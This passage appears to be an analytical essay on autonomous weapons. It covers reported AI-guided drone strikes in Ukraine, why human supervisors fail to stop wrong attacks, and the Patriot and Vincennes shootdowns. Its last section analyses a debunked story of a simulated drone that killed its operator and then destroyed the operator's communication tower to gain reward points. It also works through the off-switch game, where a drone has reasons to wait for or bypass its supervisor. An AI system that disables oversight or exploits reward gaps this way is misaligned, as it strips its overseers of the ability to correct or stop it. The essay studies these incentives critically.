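A drone without a transmitter is harder to notice, so even a link that nobody could jam would not remove all of the pressure towards autonomy. Ukrainians carry detectors that pick up drones' radio signals. On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of its Molniya drone on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, and that these detectors no longer helped. Костенко (2026) reported the warning in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, three days before the strike there that killed three people. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine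 war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that such incentives will end human targeting completely.

### What the operator loses

When the radio link fails, the operator can lose both the view of the target and the ability to call off the attack, though not always at the same time. A jammer near the target mainly disrupts the drone's receiver, which picks up the operator's commands. The video may still get through because it is received many kilometres away. The operator may therefore see a child run up to the car the drone is diving at and be unable to call off the attack.

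The length of time without control also matters. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 20 seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace moves about 28 metres in that time, which is enough to bring her next to the target, but the pilot saw the area only 20 seconds earlier. If a drone flies alone for ten minutes, the same person could be more than 800 metres from where she was at launch, and any check the crew made of the area before launch is ten minutes old.

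The operator also loses the record of the attack. Video from a piloted drone lets a unit check what it hit, at least up to the last frame it received. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or videos, which makes it hard to establish whether an attack was lawful and easy to deny that it happened. A drone can store its own video, but the explosion may destroy the recording. If the drone fails to explode, the enemy is likely to find the recording first.

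### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the three people killed: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

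On 24 August the *New York Times* reported that no pilot had steered the drone in its final approach and that AI had selected the target. The paper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the report, lists their evidence. The drone was a Molniya and flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that is made by the American company Nvidia, costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Its data were not encrypted, so the investigators could see stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which types of object the drone would recognise and attack.

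From this they concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its final target there by itself. That target was probably a propane tank. ZN.ua's *Дрон із системою штучного інтелекту самостійно обрав ціль*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, says only that propane tanks were the most likely target.

| What investigators reported finding | What it supports | What else could explain it |
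|---|---|---|
| No antennas for an operator, no radio signals | No pilot steered the drone or could call it off | A simple drone that flies to stored coordinates is silent too |
| A computer able to recognise images | The drone could have selected an object | The same computer can be used just for navigation |
| Stored terrain images | The drone could find its way without satellites | Older cruise missiles do this on the way to a target that people chose |
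| Code listing types of object | The drone was meant to search for such objects | Developers may have installed the code without using it on this flight |

Together, these findings make a fairly strong case. Because the antennas were missing, no pilot could have selected a tank on her screen during the flight. A drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need the list of object types. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). For this strike, the code seems better evidence, because the chips have many other uses. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but photographs can't show what software was running.

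Reports differ on which drone the code came from. Meduza attributes the data to the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that investigators had computers from both this attack and intact test drones. Tu.no says that they analysed chips from drones that had not exploded, which would exclude the one that killed three people. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two largely intact drones, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. The wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the *New York Times* report. If its computer did not survive, the investigators inferred its software from that of similar drones. This inference is reasonable, since Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. However, the published evidence about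 the fatal drone is indirect, and nearly all of it comes from one side in the war.

The drone also seems to have missed whatever it was aiming at. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider says it failed to manoeuvre around a building close to the petrol station, and CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall before reaching its target and scattered fragments. These accounts do not confirm one another, because they all summarise the *New York Times*. They agree that the drone hit a wall and differ only on whether it should have gone over the building or around it.

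If this account is right, a navigation failure partly caused the deaths. The recognition software may have found a propane tank correctly, or may not have had time to find anything. A drone without such software could have flown into the same wall. A pilot watching the video might have pulled up or turned away, although pilots hit buildings too. The case is good evidence of the danger of flying an explosive through a city when nobody can correct its course, but it provides very little evidence about how well AI recognises targets.

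This was only partly an accident. The operators did not mean to hit that wall, but according to the investigators, they sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, where an explosion among propane tanks could easily have killed people as well. With better navigation, the drone would have exploded where they intended.

Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these are the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. It is debatable whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A person selected the petrol station and the software selected a propane tank there, so the answer depends on which of the two counts as the target. The distinction would have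 mattered if the drone could also have attacked a tank it passed on the way, but the published accounts do not establish whether it could.

### "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used fully autonomous drones against people two years earlier. At a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy in London, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test to *New Scientist*, which published the story on 10 June 2026. According to dev.ua's summary of his account, *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area for targets and attacked them.

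The crew could neither watch nor intervene. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He added, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later checked the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy said the test had taken place two years before, and Small Wars Journal dates it to around mid-2024. The location fits that date, since Russian forces captured Bakhmut in May 2023 and began their main assault on Chasiv Yar, the next town to the west, in spring 2024. No published account gives an exact day, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed that the test happened.

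That the autonomous drones killed the soldiers is an inference. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), an Ars Technica article, notes that there was apparently no video of what the drones attacked. The soldiers and the truck were in a heavily contested area, where artillery, mines or a piloted drone could also have hit them. It is also unclear what most of the ten drones did. Several may have hit the truck, some may have crashed, and others may have attacked something that the piloted drones did not find. Nobody can tell from the bodies whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when the drones arrived.

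Kokhanovskyy is also the only named source, and he makes drones for a living, although Ars Technica says his current company did not take part in the test. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls the test the first "confirmed" case of AI systems killing people in combat. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated, and the entry adds no evidence to Kokhanovskyy's account.

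Ukraine did not repeat the test. An academic cited by Tom's Hardware concluded that it must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better, but Kokhanovskyy said that government restrictions had stopped the project. According to dev.ua, Ukraine reportedly forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack on enemy soldiers. Officials at the London event said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Without figures on how many targets the ten drones found, missed or misidentified, outsiders can't tell whether the rules held back an effective weapon.

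InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) says that flying a drone that attacks everything in an area needs careful planning and risks killing civilians or the army's own troops. A friendly patrol that gets lost and enters the area would be in the same danger as the enemy. The article also quotes a Ukrainian commander who says that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

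### Libya, Crimea and newer reports

An ambiguous sentence about an earlier case, in Libya, led to claims of the first attack by an autonomous weapon. In 2021 a UN panel of experts described fighting in March 2020, when forces of the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and soldiers. It also wrote that these systems could attack without a data connection, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

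The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. The panel stated what the drone had been programmed to do, but not whether any Kargu-2 had picked its own target or killed anyone. "Remotely engaged" could mean that an operator was in control. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. The report is therefore evidence that a weapon with this claimed capability was in the battle, but weak evidence that anyone used the capability.

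According to dev.ua, accounts from 2023 also described Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without human help. In March 2025, Bondar still said that "killer robots" were not deployed in Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Her statement may be compatible with a single secret test, but it shows how little about such attacks was public.

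In October 2025 Fedorov said that the ministry ultimately wanted to equip "100%" of frontline drones with machine vision and AI, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*. A pilot can still choose the target for such a drone, as with the Lupynis. But Meduza reports that by 31 July 2026 Fedorov, who was no longer in office, was saying that Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from attacks by these systems had been reported by late August.

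The Crimea tests seem to conflict with the Ukrainian ban, but the ban's scope is uncertain. In dev.ua's version it covers attacks on people, which would allow tests on vehicles, radars or fuel depots. Small Wars Journal describes a broader ban on AI in the last stage of an interception. Fedorov argues that automation saves soldiers, and told the *New York Times* that robots and drones should do the fighting "wherever possible". As with Arkin's argument, remote control already provides most of this benefit, so saving soldiers is a reason to let drones choose their own targets only where a pilot's link would fail.

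A larger Ukrainian plan is disputed. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) summarises a report in *The Atlantic* in which two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming. The aim was to stop flights around Moscow and put pressure on people close to the Kremlin. Preparations reportedly ended in July 2026, and an official in the Ukrainian president's office denied that the project had ever existed.

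Russia may be adding the same abilities to bigger weapons. On 12 August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider. As with the Molniya, the computer alone doesn't show that the missile selects its own targets. In November, Molfar wrote that Ukrainian intelligence was reporting drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose objects to attack. These reports describe capabilities, and neither documents another attack in as much detail as the one in Zaporizhzhia.

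### Who chose, and who could have stopped the attack

Calling all these weapons "fully autonomous" hides large differences in which decisions people made. The Lupynis test, in which a pilot selected the car, is included for comparison.

| Case | Who chose the area | Who chose the type of target | Who chose the object | Who could have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupynis test, 2026 | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot before lock-on; afterwards, at most while the link lasts |
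| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Forces of the Tripoli government | Unknown | Operator or software; disputed | An operator, if the manufacturer is right |
| Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | The people running the test | By Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones attacked anything they found | Software | Nobody after launch |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Operators, who chose one petrol station | The software's developers | Probably software, but the drone hit a wall | Nobody after launch |
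| Crimea tests, 2026 | Ukraine's armed forces | Not public | Software | Not public |

In every case where the facts are known, people chose the area. They chose a much smaller area in Zaporizhzhia than near Bakhmut, so the choice to endanger civilians was more clearly a human one, which matters for criminal liability. The Bakhmut test best fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the software had a whole area to search and nobody had picked a target in it. But the evidence for that test is much weaker than for the Zaporizhzhia strike, where investigators could examine hardware and code.

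By the available accounts, the drones in these two cases flew without a radio link from the start or had it cut on purpose, rather than losing it during the flight. Jamming helps explain why designers build such drones, but the loss of control on 6 July did not depend on jamming that day, because the operators gave up the ability to stop the drone when they launched it.

The last chance to prevent a wrong attack therefore comes before take-off instead of a few seconds before impact. Whoever launches the drone has to foresee everyone who might enter the area before it strikes. A careful commander might have come close to doing that near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, after most residents had fled, but no commander could have done it in Zaporizhzhia, a large city where people still lived and bought petrol.

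## Why human supervisors fail to stop a wrong attack

A supervisor with a working radio link can still fail to stop a wrong attack. Suppose a drone over farmland reports a rocket launcher and will attack unless its supervisor intervenes, but the target is really a lorry carrying irrigation pipes. To stop the attack, the supervisor needs enough information and time, an understanding of the weapon, the authority to intervene and an abort command that works.

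When a drone labels a lorry as a launcher, its supervisor needs more information than the drone's own conclusion to decide whether to stop the attack. If the screen shows only a box marked "launcher, 0.84", she has nothing to check the label against. A clear image or a message that farmers are laying pipes nearby would help. She has to understand that a score of 0.84 does not mean an 84 percent chance of being right, and she has to know which mode the drone is in. She needs the authority to stop the attack without asking a superior, and her superiors must not punish her if the object turns out to be a launcher after all. The abort also has to take effect before the drone hits the lorry.

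ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps noticeably up to about seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Someone deciding whether a pipe is a rocket tube may need longer than a driver, who already knows roughly what a road should look like.

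### One supervisor, twelve weapons

Suppose one person supervises 12 drones, each drone sends her one request for a decision every minute, and a proper check takes 10 seconds. Checking a minute's requests properly would take 12 × 10 = 120 seconds, twice the time she has. She can either spend 5 seconds on each request, which meets ARI's minimum but is half the time a proper check takes, or check six properly and approve the other six unread.

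If the supervisor checks every request properly, the queue grows by six requests a minute. After ten minutes, 60 requests are waiting, and she will not reach the newest for another ten minutes. If the drones need her approval to attack, the army loses targets because of the delay. If they can attack unless she objects, most attacks go ahead before she has looked at them.

Six drones might seem manageable, since they bring exactly 60 seconds of work a minute. That is true only if the requests arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, several sometimes come together, and she cannot make up for this with the seconds she spent idle earlier. For random requests that each take the same time to check, a standard formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

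average wait = T × u / (2 × (1 − u))

Here T is the time one check takes and u is the share of her time that checking fills.

| Drones | Checking work per minute | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 6 or more | 60 seconds or more | Keeps growing |

Suppose each drone will attack unless she objects, and sends its request 500 metres from the target, which it would reach in 20 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. If the video reaches her 2 seconds late, and the drone needs 4 seconds to receive an abort and turn away, she has 14 seconds to decide. A check takes 10 seconds, so a request can wait at most 4 seconds before she starts checking it. With two drones, the average request gets a full check in time, but with three it does not. Even this assumes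 she never gets tired and has no other duties.

AI can also increase the number of decisions people have to make. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) compares, as an illustration, a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. That would be about 180 times as many decisions.

### How readily people follow a machine's advice

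Even a supervisor who has time to check a machine's recommendation may not do so. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because no alarm sounded. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gives striking evidence of automation bias in decisions to kill. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change the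 answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their answer 58 percent of the time, and the 423 people in the second, online experiment did so 67 percent of the time. In those cases accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. A machine that gave advice in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid did.

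The experiment did not test soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants also had reason to follow the robot, because they were unsure of their memory, could not look at the symbol again, and never learned whether an answer was right. The experiment shows how a supervisor may behave when she has almost no information of her own to compare with the machine's.

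People who could check the advice did much better. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. When the algorithm was wrong in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 18 percent for 702 civilians of similar age and education who took the same test in 2022.

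Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful because they counted cadets as rejecting correct advice whenever the cadets kept their original answer, and they seem to have included trials in which that answer was already right. The 236 cadets made five easy identifications each, with algorithmic advice in four of the nine possible conditions, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The analysis contains 516, so few trials, if any, seem to have been excluded because the cadet was right from the start.

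The largest experiments with serving military personnel found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

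This comparison shows which adviser people trust more, but not how often they would catch either one's mistakes. Participants also knew that researchers were observing them. A reader's comment below *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts the result with reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data for suspected fighters, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. However, Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong.

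Other military studies also found people wary of AI advice. The Australian Army Research Centre concluded from realistic simulations that people may sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, no participant mentioned blindly following a robot's advice, although people who do this may not notice or admit it.

People deferred most in the experiment where they could not check the advice, and much less in the one where they could see the aircraft's features. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that being able to check the advice made the difference, but that explanation fits what happened to two American missile crews in 2003.

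### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and its missiles destroy any it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

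Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, the Patriot's computer mistook a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official British inquiry, reports that the Tornado's flight matched the computer's profile of such missiles. The programmers had based this profile on many kinds of missile from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq.

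A second check should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The battery sent an encrypted electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without any warning to the crew. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted challenge because it had not loaded the codes.

The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile symbol coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide. A better picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery.

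The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered general threats but did not concentrate on false alarms. One crew fired on a Tornado jet, and both men aboard died. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules.

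The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute, and its figure is better evidence than ARI's claim that the operator had less than ten seconds. A minute is twelve times the minimum ARI proposes, so a five-second rule would not have saved the Tornado. The crew lacked independent information, and their training discouraged them from using the time they had.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before a Patriot could fire. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, a U.S. Army psychologist, had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

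On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" of the threat. But the agreement between the two batteries would have been strong evidence only if they were unlikely to make the same error.

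Accounts differ on what happened next. According to the official summary, as reported by the *Post*, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only to prepare. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, killing the Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

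According to the official summary, people wrongly decided to fire based on bad information, but in Hawley's account nobody decided to fire. Both may be describing the same order, since Hawley calls the order he describes "tantamount to an order to engage". In his account, a safeguard meant to restore human control failed because the officer was not thinking about how it worked with the automatic mode.

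An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer, on the grounds that he could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. U.S. Central Command told the *Post* that it would take no disciplinary action.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the way the Patriot operated suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and, by mistake, two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The radars of the roughly 60 batteries in the area could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could produce false alarms, as it did with the farm vehicles in the valley.

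### The Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, an American crew had made nearly the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The U.S. Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported an Iranian fighter descending towards them. The captain had less than four minutes to decide.

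Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude and code, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate the system's role when they write that it had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. One operator also reported a military code, which probably came from a different aircraft.

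A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner as well. The crew of the *Vincennes* might have spared the airliner if they had trusted its recorded altitude more. Both crews needed to compare the suspected threat with other evidence, such as its altitude over time or the routes that friendly and civilian aircraft were using.

### Could training, better displays and fewer weapons help?

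Defenders of human supervision can reply that armies know how to correct the causes of these failures. Crews can train on false alarms, designers can improve the displays, and commanders can give each person fewer weapons to supervise. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control of the Patriot, with changes to its software, displays and training.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training helps. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for knowledge of AI and performance in practice rounds. But West Point selects its cadets as well as training them, and the study could not separate the two effects. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although in this experiment the description was unrelated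 to whether the advice was right. A reassuring label could have the same effect in a real unit.

The content of training also matters. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, which included being taught to trust the system. Drills with realistic false alarms might have prepared the crew better, but they would also have to include real threats, because a crew that learns to always wait may let a missile through.

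Vigilance is harder to train than recognition. After the shootdowns, an American general asked Hawley's organisation how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A more accurate weapon can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose 2 percent of a drone's requests to attack are wrong and its supervisor catches 80 percent of those, so 4 wrong attacks get through in every 1,000 requests. If engineers halve the error rate but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half the mistakes, 5 get through.

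Better displays can correct some faults cheaply. A warning that readying the launchers would start an attack might have saved the F/A-18. Explaining the AI's advice is a less certain remedy. In *Black Box Warfare*, more information made people as willing to approve strikes recommended by the AI as those recommended by officers. This helps if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, the explanation has to help people notice. Listing "long tube, hot engine, wheels" beside the lorry full of pipes would make the mistake more convincing, while a picture taken from the side might expose it.

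Some designers would deliberately slow the supervisor down. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses tools that make operators question a recommendation before accepting it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice, and cite an experiment in which such methods reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. We don't know whether these methods would work in combat, and they take time. If forming her own judgement first adds 5 seconds to each check, the supervisor in the example needs 15 seconds, but she had only 14 even with no queue.

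The remaining option is to give each supervisor fewer weapons. None of these experiments varied that number, so the case for it rests mainly on the arithmetic that fewer weapons can leave more time for each one. But the Patriot crew had a minute for one track and still fired, because the time did not give them the information they lacked. Smaller workloads also require more people. With two drones per person, the 12 drones in the example need six supervisors on duty at once, and the army loses much of the saving in staff that made the drones attractive.

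## Whether a weapon could resist or turn on its own side

People who worry about weapons escaping human control often imagine a machine that deliberately attacks its own side or prevents them from stopping it. This is the last of the three meanings of loss of control given in the first section, and the hardest to bring about. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado did not resist its crew, and an order to hold fire would have stopped it. To resist or attack its own side, a weapon would need a goal that its operator can obstruct, some model of the operator or the off switch good enough to predict that an abort order will get in the way, and a means of acting on that prediction.

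### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that turned on its operator. According to PolitiFact, he said the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. Training had reinforced that destroying the sites was preferred, so when the human said no, the drone attacked the human. Hamilton explained that "it got its points by killing that threat" (DroneXL, 2023). In his story, after further training taught the drone not to kill its operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

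None of this happened. On 2 June the Society added a correction to its website, saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. The original version had already spread widely online, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. According to The War Zone, Hamilton also said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated", but he still called the story "a plausible outcome".

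The story's plausibility depends on what the drone does if it receives no instruction from its operator, which the story leaves vague. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator would forbid three of the attacks. With her alive, the drone earns 70 points. If silence counts as permission, killing her first raises the total to 100. But if the drone needs her approval for each attack, it earns nothing once she is dead. Killing the operator therefore raises the drone's score only if she is on the loop (able to veto attacks) rather than in the loop (required to approve them).

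The drone would also have to discover the tactic by trying it in training. The simulator would therefore need to include an operator whom the drone can hit and whose vetoes stop when she dies. The simulator in the AlphaDogfight Trials did not include such an operator. Engineers who added one would have some reason to consider what happens if the drone shoots at her.

The second half of the story, about the tower, is more convincing. If the engineers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, the drone gets only 50 points by killing her but still gets 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty. It therefore leaves her alone and destroys the tower. This exploits a gap in the reward, as the unforeseen tactics of the dogfighting programs did.

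### The off-switch game

In Hamilton's story, a veto only means lost points. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that instead treats a veto as information about what its operator wants.

In their game, the human has an off switch, but the robot can disable it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the planned action is good or bad for her.

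Suppose a drone plans an attack that is worth +10 to its supervisor with a probability of 0.8, because the target is right, and −20 with a probability of 0.2, because it is wrong:

attack at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

wait for a reliable supervisor = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If a drone waits for a reliable supervisor to allow a good attack or veto a bad one, it keeps the possible gain and avoids the possible loss. Leaving its off switch alone therefore has the higher expected value, even without a separate rule about obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is always better if the human decides correctly and the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

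A drone that only collects points has no such reason to wait. If it earns 10 points for every attack, right or wrong, and the supervisor vetoes a fifth of them, it averages 8 points if it waits and 10 if it attacks at once.

Human error weakens the result even for a drone with the right goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool: it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it takes to make waiting for the human worse than acting. In the table below, the fallible supervisor gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, whether the attack is good or bad.

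| Drone's confidence that the target is right | Attack at once | Wait for a perfect supervisor | Wait for the fallible supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At a confidence of 0.80, waiting for the fallible supervisor is still well worthwhile, but at 0.99 the drone does better on average by bypassing her. A recogniser's confidence scores are often wrong outside the conditions it was trained for. If the true probability is 0.80 and the software puts it at 0.99, the drone will attack at once, for an average value of 4, when waiting would have been worth 7.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident system will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

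If a supervisor approves everything, like the operator who accepts her software's 301st recommendation without looking, waiting for approval is worth exactly 4, the same as attacking at once. In this model, automation bias therefore also removes the drone's incentive to wait.

In the original game, waiting loses nothing, but in combat a target can drive away. If the target escapes half the time, waiting for even a perfect supervisor is worth only 0.5 × 8 = 4, no better than attacking at once. If it escapes more often, attacking at once is better. The argument that a weapon would preserve its off switch is therefore strongest when there is plenty of time and weakest in the fast engagements for which most armies want autonomy.

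Later work generalises the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human's messages about her preferences, and repeats the warning that a robot has less incentive to defer to an irrational human if it is too certain of what she wants.

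The game still covers only one decision, and the human's veto is the robot's only source of information about whether the action is good. A drone also has sensors, and its software may treat their data as enough to judge the action without its supervisor. The argument also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for its supervisor, as she would judge it, and nobody has shown how to give a weapon that goal.

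### What a small drone lacks

A small drone like the Lupynis does none of this reasoning. In flight, its recogniser has no reward to maximise and usually no longer learns. The autopilot compares the drone's heading with the direction of the target and moves the controls to reduce the difference. Neither program has any information about an operator. If an abort order arrives, separate code ends the attack, and no output from the recogniser can stop that code.

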